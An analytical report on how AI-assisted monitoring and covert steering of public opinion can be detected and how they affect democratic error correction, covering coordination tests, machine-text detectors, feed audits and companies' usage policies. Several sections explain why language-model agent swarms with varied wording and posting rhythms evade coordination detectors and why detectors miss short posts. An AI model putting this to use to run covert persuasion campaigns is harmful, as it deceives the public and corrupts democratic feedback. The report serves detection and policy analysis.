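So far, however, the known campaigns have mostly failed to get real people to pay attention, which a swarm would need to do. The accounts OpenAI examined in the tariff campaign's wider network had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them. In an eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion by a chatbot also had very little effect on opinion. The experiment only partly tests the forecast, because each user heard from one assistant, whereas a swarm would work by making a view look popular.

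The known cases are also a biased sample, because OpenAI's reports overrepresent careless operators and are much less likely to include a competent swarm. The small audiences of the operations that companies have caught are therefore weak evidence about how many people any missed operations reached.

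## How monitoring and steering can be detected

Monitoring is harder to detect than steering, because copying public posts changes nothing that the people who wrote them can see. Outsiders usually learn of it from paperwork. Steering has to reach people, so its accounts and messages are visible and researchers can test them.

### Finding out who is reading

In February 2011 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would monitor forums, blogs and message boards. It did not say what its contractor would look for. In April the privacy group EPIC asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. The department released nothing, so EPIC sued in December and received 285 pages a month later.

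The pages showed that the department was paying General Dynamics, a defence company, to look for reports that "reflect adversely" on the department or the government. The contractor also had to collect "positive and negative reports" on agencies including ICE, similar to the count of "negative references" that ICE requested in 2025. One sample summary quoted people who opposed moving Guantanamo detainees to a prison in Standish, Michigan. At a House hearing in February 2012, officials testified that the department did not monitor public reaction to government proposals. EPIC wrote to Congress that the documents contradicted this testimony. The suit eventually produced more than 500 pages, and a federal court awarded EPIC $30,000 in 2013.

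The suit revealed what the programme searched for, but EPIC knew to ask about the programme only because the department had announced it. The department also argued that it could withhold entire contracts. Requests can take years. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, asked seven agencies about social media surveillance in May 2018, received no documents and sued the following January.

Procurement searches can reveal a system before anyone builds it. In April 2018 the Department of Homeland Security sought a contractor for a system to track journalists, bloggers and social media users, and EPIC sued the next month to block it. EPIC's *Social Media Monitoring* (2018) cites a count of 157 American jurisdictions that had each spent at least $10,000 on monitoring software, though such counts miss small purchases. Only 18 of the 157 had a public policy on its use.

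A platform can check its server logs for clients that copy posts in bulk. But the logs don't show why someone is copying, and a scraper that spreads its requests over many addresses can look like many ordinary readers. SocioSpyder, a tool the FBI bought, was advertised as "minimizing the footprint left by investigative teams". Platforms can also act on reports rather than logs. In the best-known case, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter restricted the access of Geofeedia, which sold monitoring to police, after reports that police had used it to identify and arrest protesters.

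Companies that sell access to language models can read what their customers type, which is how OpenAI found the accounts it banned. But a request to label 10,000 posts as positive or negative looks much the same from a hotel chain as from a police bureau. Open-weight (downloadable) models, such as the Llama model in the "Qianyue" code, are a larger gap in detection. An office that runs one privately has no account for a provider to ban, and no outsider holds a log of its prompts. Outsiders may learn of the monitoring only from a leak or from its effects, so a search that finds no monitoring is weak evidence that there is none.

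### Shared names and copied text

Account metadata, such as names and creation dates, can expose steering without anyone judging the messages. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same handle (the changeable name after the @ sign) at different times. Changing a handle is ordinary, but they found 23 accounts that took the same handle within five days. Another six accounts passed among themselves seven handles, some for Donald Trump and some against him, apparently to collect donations from both sides.

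Copied text is another trace. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, searched nearly two years of posts that X had classed as Japanese and found 734,173 accounts that mostly repeated the same Chinese wordings. X had already suspended 97% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. Their posts were overwhelmingly non-political. The most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of these matched exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links and spaces. Such small variations are easy to undo, but copies are much harder to detect when a language model rewrites the whole sentence.

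### A coordination test, worked through

Coordination tests look for pairs of accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. Suppose 1,000 links are circulating, all equally popular, and two unconnected accounts each share 20 of them at random. Each of the first account's 20 links has a 20 in 1,000 chance of being among the second's, so the two have 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 links in common on average. The chance of exactly k links in common is

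P(k) = C(20, k) × C(980, 20 − k) / C(1,000, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up for 8 links or more gives about 6 in 10 billion. That sounds like proof of a connection, but an investigator who checks every pair has many chances to see a coincidence. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs.

| Links in common, at least | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 10,000 accounts |
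|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 6 | 9 in 10 million | 46 |
| 8 | 6 in 10 billion | 0.03 |

Four links in common is ten times the average, but a cut-off of four would wrongly flag 23,000 unconnected pairs of accounts. If all links were equally popular, even one pair reaching a cut-off of eight would be strong evidence of a connection.

Links are never equally popular. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 links are so popular that every account takes 10 of its 20 from them. Two unconnected accounts then share 2.1 links on average, and about 1,200 pairs reach the cut-off of 8 shared links by chance.

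Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for similarity that arises by chance. They randomise who shared what, while keeping the number of items each account shared and the approximate popularity of each item, and check how often the shuffled data show as much similarity as the real data. The correction matters most for very active accounts. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, two unconnected accounts that had each used 10 hashtags typically scored about 0.2, while two that had each used 500 scored above 0.9.

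One detection method was tested on nine influence operations that Twitter had identified. The measure, AUC, is the chance that the method ranks a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored 0.97 or more on operations from Cuba and Venezuela but 0.34 on one from Iran, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious. About half of the operations' accounts had too little activity for the method to score them.

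### Fans, activists and members of Congress

Shuffling corrects for popular links but not for shared interests. Suppose 200 real fans of a band, with nobody directing them, each share 20 links from the same 50 interviews and videos. Two fans will have 8 links in common on average, and about 12,200 pairs (61%) will reach the cut-off.

Real movements also coordinate their activity. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025) finds that K-pop fans were the movement's largest group and kept up joint activity under the hashtag for more than 18 months. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) tested for coordination on Twitter during Britain's 2019 election and found seven coordinated groups, including women protesting a change to their pension age and people protesting a retrospective tax. The researchers judged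 both groups harmless only after also examining their posts.

An ordinary website feature can also cause false positives in tests for coordinated posting. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) points out that readers who use a popular site's share button post identical text, sometimes within seconds of one another.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, measured how often a program mistakes ordinary communities for state campaigns. They trained it on ten state campaigns and on ordinary communities, including members of the US Congress and academics. Its F1 score was 0.98 on later activity by the campaigns in its training data, but 0.71 on new campaigns. With three ordinary communities per campaign, 60% of the activity it flagged came from a campaign. With nine, 28% did, partly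 because the program was also trained on fewer campaigns. On a real platform, ordinary communities outnumber campaigns by far more than nine to one. One of the program's most frequent errors was classifying Congress's reaction to the 2019 State of the Union address as a state campaign.

A coordination test can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't show that a group is fake. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) recommends looking for several signals at once, which rules out many coincidences. However, devoted fans may still share links, hashtags and posting times.

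### Detectors of machine-written text

If the accounts use a language model, a detector might recognise its writing. Many detectors measure how predictable each token is to a language model and average the result over the text. In a short text the average rests on few tokens, so it varies more, and more human writing crosses the cut-off by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for this. If human writing has the same average score at every length, a cut-off set on texts of n₀ tokens wrongly flags this share of human texts of n tokens:

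1 − Φ(z √(n / n₀))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and z is 1.645 for a cut-off meant to flag 5%. The formula gives 36% for a cut-off set at 200 tokens and used at 10. The measured rate for Binoculars, a free detector, was 29%.

The post by the woman with no water, including her plea to vote for the new mains, is about 20 tokens long. At that length, the same cut-off would flag 24% of human texts. A separate cut-off for 20-token texts brings false flags back to about 5%, but Binoculars then catches only 13% of machine-written texts. If 1,000 of 100,000 such posts were machine-written, it would flag 130 of them and 4,950 posts by real people.

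Commercial detectors do much better on longer texts, but their results depend on which model wrote the text.

| Test | Texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, Janga and Zhan | 10 tokens | About 5% | 11% |
| Binoculars, Janga and Zhan | 200 tokens | About 5% | 59% |
| Pangram, Nakajima and Mizuno | Scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model |
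| Pangram and GPTZero, *Synthetic Sources?* | Abstracts, news, Reddit posts and others | 0 of 200 | All |

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model. A detector they trained only on earlier Meta models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, though the same approach had caught more than 99% for the model before it. Running 23 detectors together, one per model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts.

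The perfect scores in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) come from model-generated text, which may be easier to recognise than rewritten human text. With no errors in 200 human texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Even good detectors disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they gave different answers on 118.

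The closest test to the broken water main case is Zhou and Zhan's *CrisisFake* (2026), which uses short posts about disasters. Fourteen detector set-ups did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. With a cut-off strict enough to keep false flags rare, the best of them caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts. Training a detector on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but a simple program using only seven surface features of the text reached 0.78 on a similar comparison, so the trained detector had probably learned patterns specific to one dataset.

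Correctly determining whether AI wrote a post would not settle whether the post is covert steering, because a resident may use a chatbot to correct her English, and the officials in Zhanggong wrote their fake comments by hand.

### Auditing a feed from outside

Steering by ranking needs no fake accounts or messages, so these tests would not find it. Researchers look for it with sock puppets, which are test accounts they train to behave like particular kinds of user. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 such accounts, posing as people aged 22 to 25. The team trained them with political videos and checked that TikTok had learned each account's leaning. The team collected the recommendations without playing them, because playing one can change what TikTok recommends next.

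Such audits can find political skew in recommendations, as *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) did. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit of X during the same election, which used 120 test accounts and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from being shown to people who didn't follow them.

Finding out why a feed favors one tone is harder than showing that it does. In the town, 80 of the day's 400 posts about water are cheerful or neutral, so a ranking that ignored tone would put about 10 of them in the first 50 posts of a test account's feed. If 40 appeared there, chance could not explain it, but the platform might have promoted them to calm people, or they might have drawn more likes. Test accounts also behave more simply than people do, and according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You*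 (2026), earlier TikTok audits mainly studied the web version instead of the phone app.

Platforms also offer researchers direct access to data, which European law requires of the largest ones. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked how complete this access is. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram showed to two test accounts around elections, then looked for them through the official research tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. Most of Instagram's gap came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100, which would exclude about 2.5% of those posts.

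Other gaps matter more for detecting steering. The tools left out labels that appear, from their names, to mark posts the platform has demoted. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to reach researchers, who may therefore never see a fake account that the platform removes within a day. At the last check, 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Both companies require researchers to delete their copies of posts that disappear, so researchers who comply cannot keep an archive of deleted posts like the one King and colleagues used to study Chinese censorship.

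### What language-model agents do to these tests

Coordination tests work because accounts run in bulk, by hand or with simple software, tend to repeat each other. Agents built on language models can each have their own voice, interests and posting hours. If forty of them share different links, any two will have about as many links in common as two unrelated accounts, and the test won't flag them. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied wording and posting rhythms to defeat older detectors that look for synchronized accounts.

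Some patterns are harder to remove because the accounts still share a purpose. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, suggests watching for accounts that divide up roles, a story that moves through a series of sources, and messages that change after feedback. Among the town's forty contented residents, for example, one might always raise the subject and others always agree. They might all switch from "the water is fine" to "the repair is on schedule" on the day people start ridiculing the first message.

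In another simulation, reported in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents with minimal information about their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as agents that planned together. An investigator might therefore find no orders to intercept, but could still detect a pattern in the accounts' behavior. Both results come from simulated networks, and nobody has shown how well these signals work on a live platform.

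Genuine activists can resemble a covert operation because they also divide up roles and change their slogans. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. Account histories can help. In a campaign about a town's broken water main, for example, most real residents will have mentioned the town before the break. But an operator who runs personas for years can build up a history too. Platforms hold better evidence, such as the devices, network addresses and payment details behind each account. Outside researchers can't see these records, so to detect the most careful operations they depend on what the platform chooses to investigate and publish.

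## What monitoring and steering do to democratic error correction

Investigators will miss some covert campaigns, and how much harm those campaigns do depends largely on whether people can still notice that a policy is failing and get it changed. Philosophers have long asked how democracies do this, and their answers help identify where monitoring is useful and where steering is dangerous.

### Popper, Dewey and Anderson

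In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thought political theorists since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule instead. The simplest solution he knew was to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He thought people who have lived through a government's time in office are somewhat qualified to judge it, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right.

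Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on the government's record. Voters can only judge that record if they know who did what, which is one reason he disliked coalitions, where each party can blame the others. Covert steering creates a similar problem, because voters can't hold a government to account for messages they believe came from their neighbours. Przeworski builds on Popper in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* and argues that the mere possibility of changing governments can prevent violence. A losing side that expects another chance has a reason to wait. Opponents would have less reason to wait if a government managed the public mood so well that they expected never to win.

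The American philosopher John Dewey paid more attention to what happens between elections. He defined a public as the people who suffer serious consequences from dealings they took no part in, and who need someone to look after their interests. A public organises itself once its members recognise those consequences. Suppose a town's water main breaks because a contractor sold the council cheap pipe, and residents who had no part in the sale lose their water. As long as each household thinks its own plumbing is at fault, the residents can't act as a public.

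*The Epistemology of Democracy* (Anderson, 2006) develops Dewey's idea into an account of democracy as collective learning. People in different positions know different things about a problem. They pool that knowledge in discussion and choose a policy by voting, and elections and protests then provide feedback on how the policy is working. Anderson's case study is community forestry groups in South Asia, which made worse use of what people knew because they suppressed women's participation. In much of the region women collect the firewood, so they are likely to be the first to know how closing a forest affects a household.

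Dissent can be useful even when the dissenters lose the vote. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter objects that philosophers who value democracy for reaching correct answers tend to treat continuing dissent as a sign of error, although it may reveal something people do not yet understand. A mood report that gives only the majority's view would leave out that information.

### From a dry tap to a repair

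These accounts suggest a chain of five links: failure, grievance, expression, signal and response. The water main breaks, residents get angry, some post about it, the council or other residents learn how widespread the problem is, and the council either repairs the main or loses the next election.

Monitoring mainly strengthens the fourth link. It collects complaints people have already made and delivers them faster than a petition would, but it delivers them to whoever pays for the report. If the mayor's dashboard shows that 400 households have no water, the mayor knows the scale of the failure, while each household may still think it is alone. A conscientious mayor will send engineers anyway, but if the mayor is negligent, nobody outside the office has the information needed to force a repair.

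Steering can damage any link after the first. A chatbot might weaken residents' grievance by convincing them that five days without water is normal. Forty fake accounts posing as contented neighbours might make a real resident too embarrassed to complain, and their posts would also distort the count. Persuasion does damage when the grievance fades but the fault remains. It is harmless, and may even help, if the grievance rests on a mistake, such as the belief that the council has sent nobody when a crew has been digging since dawn.

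A state can also prevent what people express from becoming a signal. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality after a live microphone caught Xi discussing long lifespans with Vladimir Putin. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

Good technology does not guarantee that officials will pass on a warning. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting outbreaks. According to *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), the Wuhan authorities failed to use it when the new coronavirus appeared, and repeatedly reported "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended.

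### Who gets heard

The best argument for monitoring is that it can pick up the views of people whom elections and polls miss. Elections come every few years, and one vote has to cover every issue. Children and most foreign residents can't vote. Polls cover only the questions that somebody thought of in advance. A system that reads posts in several languages can detect an unexpected problem on the day it starts, as people describe it in their own words. Most people post nothing, so monitoring can supplement polls and elections but can't replace them.

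Authoritarian governments have a greater need for information about public opinion because they lack free elections and a free press. Farrell and colleagues note that these governments have long relied on petitions and secret opinion surveys. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), the Chinese state tries to keep the internet useful to the central government as a source of information while preventing people from using it to organise. If this works, one would expect local officials to respond to online complaints.

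For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to the online forums of 2,103 Chinese county governments and randomly varied the wording. About a third of the counties responded to the basic request, and considerably more responded when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government or to take collective action. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing party member did not help. Because the wording was randomly assigned, the experiment is strong evidence about what prompts a reply. It is much weaker evidence about whether officials fix the problem, since they can answer politely and do nothing.

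In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Chen studied the next step by comparing complaints that citizens had posted publicly with a Chinese monitoring agency's internal reports to its superiors. The agency systematically left out accusations of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people with patronage ties to them. It mostly omitted the wrongdoing rather than inventing a different story. In the town, such a report might accurately describe low water pressure in the east but leave out that the pipe supplier is the deputy mayor's cousin.

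Together, the two studies suggest that monitoring has some benefit. Online complaints do reach Chinese officials and sometimes get an answer, but the people who compile the reports can protect their friends, so the mayor would learn more about burst pipes than about who had profited from them.

Officials can also use their information against the people who complain. In 2022, depositors in the Chinese province of Henan wanted to protest after losing access to their savings in a rural bank scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that local officials apparently stopped them from travelling by turning their covid health codes red.

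### Grievances that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification and used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his account, people decide whether to protest partly based on how many others are already protesting.

Suppose that one of ten residents will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the other seven need to see three, four, and so on up to nine. The first resident protests and nobody follows, because nobody is willing to be second. If one of the two who needed to see two protesters becomes a little angrier and needs to see only one, she joins. That makes two protesters, so the next resident joins, and eventually all ten are protesting. In either case, an observer the day before would have seen only one discontented resident.

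Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called the ruler's side of the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think, so the ruler can't tell real support from pretence. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that governments benefit when people overestimate how closely they are being watched, because people then censor themselves more than the state could force them to. But this self-censorship also leads the government to overestimate people's loyalty.

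When aggrieved residents stop posting, officials may not be warned about a problem. Suppose 30 of every 100 residents are aggrieved, and the council's staff must alert the mayor when complaints reach 25% of posts. If everyone posts once, 30% of posts are complaints and the staff alert the mayor. If half of the aggrieved residents stay silent, only 15 of the remaining 85 posts are complaints, or about 18%, and nobody alerts the mayor.

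In general, if g is the share of residents who are aggrieved, s the share of those who still post, and c the share of the other residents who post, then

reported share = g·s / (g·s + (1 − g)·c)

The example sets g at 0.3, s at 0.5 and c at 1. It also assumes that each person who speaks posts once and that the system collects every post and labels it correctly. The next table varies these conditions.

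| Per 100 residents | Complaints | Other posts | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 aggrieved, everyone posts | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Half of the aggrieved fall silent | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| That half post praise instead | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Half of all residents fall silent | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Only the contented lose interest, and half stop posting | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| 40 aggrieved, three-quarters of them silent | 10 | 60 | 14% |

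Silence distorts the report only when it is related to grievance. If fear or boredom halves everyone's posting equally, the share stays at 30%. On an ordinary platform where contented people have little to say, the dashboard may exaggerate unhappiness. In the last row, the town has become angrier and more frightened, but the report shows an improvement.

The alarm can fail even when most aggrieved residents keep posting. If seven of the 30 stop, the reported share falls to 24.7%, just below the 25% threshold. If half of the aggrieved never post, the alarm will not sound until 40% of the town is aggrieved. An office could correct the report only if an anonymous survey showed that aggrieved residents were half as likely to post as others.

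### How much people hold back

The one-half figure in the example is only an illustration. Researchers have tried to measure chilling effects by studying how people behave when they learn that someone may be watching.

The best-known study is Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles for 32 months before and after the leaks. Views fell by roughly 20%, and the longer-term trend also turned downward.

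These data record behaviour, so they do not depend on self-reports. But the news reached everyone at about the same time, so Penney could not randomly assign some readers to hear it. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have raised interest in terrorism, and some of the later fall could be interest returning to normal. Reading an encyclopedia also differs from complaining about a council, and people might be more cautious about one than the other.

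Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, showed them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes, and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Among people who had seen the reminder and thought surveillance was justified, those who believed that most others disagreed with them were less willing to speak. Unlike Penney's study, the experiment used random assignment, but it measured intentions towards a fictional post, and 255 people is a small sample to divide into several groups.

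Stoycheff's result suggests that monitoring and fake consensus could reinforce each other. The forty contented neighbours make a resident feel outnumbered, and she may then be less willing to speak if she knows the council reads posts. Stoycheff's experiment did not include fake accounts, so this is an inference.

Self-censorship seems to be more common in China. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 Chinese social media users said that they censored themselves to some degree. Their reasons included avoiding deleted posts, account suspension and a police summons. That share includes people who occasionally decided not to post a joke as well as people who stopped writing about politics, so it can't be used as the figure for the silent half in the example. It also leaves out people too wary to admit to self-censorship.

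The same survey found that users who considered self-censorship necessary felt a stronger effect from it on their mood and desire to speak, and that this stronger effect was associated with more support for censorship. These users also tended to respond by changing their own behaviour instead of questioning the system. If the researchers are right about the direction of causation, long exposure to censorship can weaken people's grievances as well as the expression of them. A one-time survey can't establish that direction, because people who already support censorship may be more likely to call self-censorship necessary.

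Americans also have new reasons for caution. For example, Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes the round-the-clock monitoring that ICE asked contractors about. Researchers could test the effect of such monitoring by comparing how often people post about immigration and about other subjects, before and after the plans become public.

### What a censor's model can't learn

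Fear also affects the language models that read the posts. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns of two feedback loops: people censor themselves when they expect surveillance, and censorship of web text lowers the quality of models trained on it.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, measured the second problem. He used 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity, according to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang reports in his paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people say what they had been holding back. He called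 this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

Training the model on more censored posts barely improved it, but adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it significantly. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls it ironic that the free world helps the censor. Law thinks the help is limited, because people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that people on Western platforms do not need. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that censors learn fewer of the codes.

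A company model from 2023 or earlier may be a poor guide to what is possible now. Modern language models have usually been trained on a great deal of uncensored text before anyone uses them on Chinese posts, so they may already have much of the benefit that Yang got from Twitter. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. That is certainly true of posts that people never write, but testing it on the coded posts they do write would require repeating the experiment with a current model.

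Censorship can also change what a model treats as good or bad. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained the same kind of language-processing program on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and collective action. A sentiment classifier built on the Baidu version might therefore mark a neutral report of a protest as negative. Yang points out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored text can also reach the training data of models that democracies build.

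Farrell, Newman and Wallace worry about what happens when a ruler acts on such a model's output. Rulers choose what the model looks for and interpret what it finds, so its output tends to reflect their own assumptions while looking objective. If police train a model on past arrests, for example, it will direct them to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the suspicion. The same bias occurs in democracies, but there the people it harms can protest and sometimes win.

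They also cite China's campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials moved people from their village homes into city flats to improve the statistics. Some of those people then fell back into poverty. Farrell later described the essay's boldly stated arguments as "plausibility claims" and credited Yang with supplying evidence. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which repression raises what a dictator stands to lose, so the dictator promotes loyal people over competent ones and bad decisions become more likely.

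The strongest evidence on the other side is *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues linked Chinese procurement contracts with records of local unrest. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and those purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition does not depend on people speaking honestly, so it avoids Yang's problem. The result also shows that a government can become more secure without becoming better informed, since protest is one of the ways a government gets feedback in Anderson's account.

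Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying a person whom the state already suspects. Finding unknown opponents is much harder because they are even rarer than the town's angry posts, so false alarms far outnumber real finds. With ten real threats in a million people, a system that is right 99% of the time would flag about 10,000 harmless people. If police visited everyone flagged, nearly all the people they visited would be harmless and would learn to be more careful, and the silent share in the earlier example would grow.

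China's "zero covid" policy is an example of a late correction. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, people in several cities protested, holding up blank sheets of paper as a statement against censorship. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the policy, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. The policy was also straining the economy, so the protests were not the only reason for the change. But years of monitoring had not led to a gradual adjustment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tight control and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

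### A common push on 1,001 voters

Steering can also work without frightening anyone, by changing how people vote. An eighteenth-century French mathematician, the Marquis de Condorcet, showed that a large group of voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. Suppose 1,001 voters must choose between two plans for the water main, one of which is better, and each voter independently has probability p of choosing it. The chance that at least 501 of them do so is

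P = sum of C(1001, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 501 to 1,001

With p at 52%, the average number of correct votes is about 520.5 and the standard deviation is about 15.8. The average is more than one standard deviation above the 501 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a campaign lowers every voter's p by three points, to 49%, the average falls to 490.5 and the majority is right only about 26% of the time.

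| Situation | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1,001 voters, each right 52% of the time | 90% |
| A push of one point against the better plan, to 51% | 74% |
| A push of three points, to 49% | 26% |
| Half the voters pushed down three points, half pushed up three | 90% |
| Everyone pushed towards the better plan, to 55% | 99.9% |
| Voters right 55% of the time on half of all issues and 49% on the rest | 63% |
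| 10,001 voters, each right 52% of the time | Over 99.9% |
| 10,001 voters, each right 49% of the time | 2% |

The direction of the push matters more than its size. Opposing campaigns that reach equal numbers of voters can cancel out, and a truthful campaign can improve the result. A larger electorate does not protect against a push that reaches everyone, because adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is right less than 50% of the time, just as it makes the majority more reliable above that threshold. In the row with two kinds of issue, the average voter is as competent as in the first row, but everyone does badly on the same issues, and the majority is right only 63% of the time.

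Real voters watch the same news and talk to one another, so they are not independent and the starting figure of 90% is too optimistic. They also differ in knowledge, sometimes vote tactically, and often disagree about what would count as the better plan. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund sees fatal obstacles to basing the case for democracy on Condorcet's theorem. Anderson prefers Dewey's account because it includes discussion and feedback. In *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Schwartzberg (2015) also warns against justifying democracy by its record of wise decisions, because the evidence comes from limited settings.

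A push of three points is plausible, although the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion moved a hypothetical vote by only about one point, and possibly not at all. Shared tools could also influence many voters in the same way without anyone planning it. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six companies' models shifted opinion across 12 topics. If most voters consulted such models, their mistakes could become more alike. But the shifts in opinion tended to match the effects of deliberation, so this common influence might also make majorities wiser.

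Successful steering of public opinion is harder to detect than self-censorship. An anonymous survey can reveal grievances that people hide, but people who have been persuaded will sincerely give pollsters their new opinion. If steering led a town to prefer the worse plan for its water main, polls, posts and votes would all favor that plan.

Democracy as Popper describes it can survive that mistake because voters get another chance after living with the result. If the new main also breaks, the council will struggle to convince people with dry taps that they have water, but will find it easier to convince them that somebody else is to blame.

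## Should a language model help?

Most of the systems described so far depend on a supplier. A council that wants a language model to read its residents' posts usually rents one from a company. The company can refuse the work through its usage policy, through its contract with the council, or by training the model to decline certain requests. It can't refuse an office that has already downloaded its model and runs it privately.

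### Where the companies' rules stop

The most specific rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy. Customers may not track a person without consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations", even if they only analyse old data. They may not build systems that infer a person's emotions, "except for medical or safety reasons", or that pick out content for a government to censor. But Anthropic allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis", provided the customer does not use it for a banned purpose.

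That exception doesn't settle whether a mood dashboard is allowed. A group total normally depends on labels for single posts, and labelling the woman's post "afraid" infers one person's emotion, even if the council sees only the total. A customer could also avoid the emotion rule by asking whether posts are negative, since sentiment is not an emotion. Anthropic sets minimum group sizes in its own Clio system but none in the policy, so a total for a street of four households might count as aggregated. The policy also doesn't define "safety reasons", and ICE gave safety as its reason for wanting the count of negative references.

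Police work has a similar grey area. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* restricted surveillance and profiling but supported "appropriate back-office and analytical use". A police force could describe a weekly report on public mood as either surveillance or analysis. Government customers may also get different terms, because Anthropic can tailor its restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate.

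OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the red lines for every deployment include "persecution or mass surveillance", manipulation, and "eroding participation in civic processes". The red lines don't define mass surveillance. A weekly count of negative posts covers everyone who posts, so it is "mass", but many people would not call it surveillance if it identifies nobody. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* were mostly about teenagers, false premises and the models' limits.

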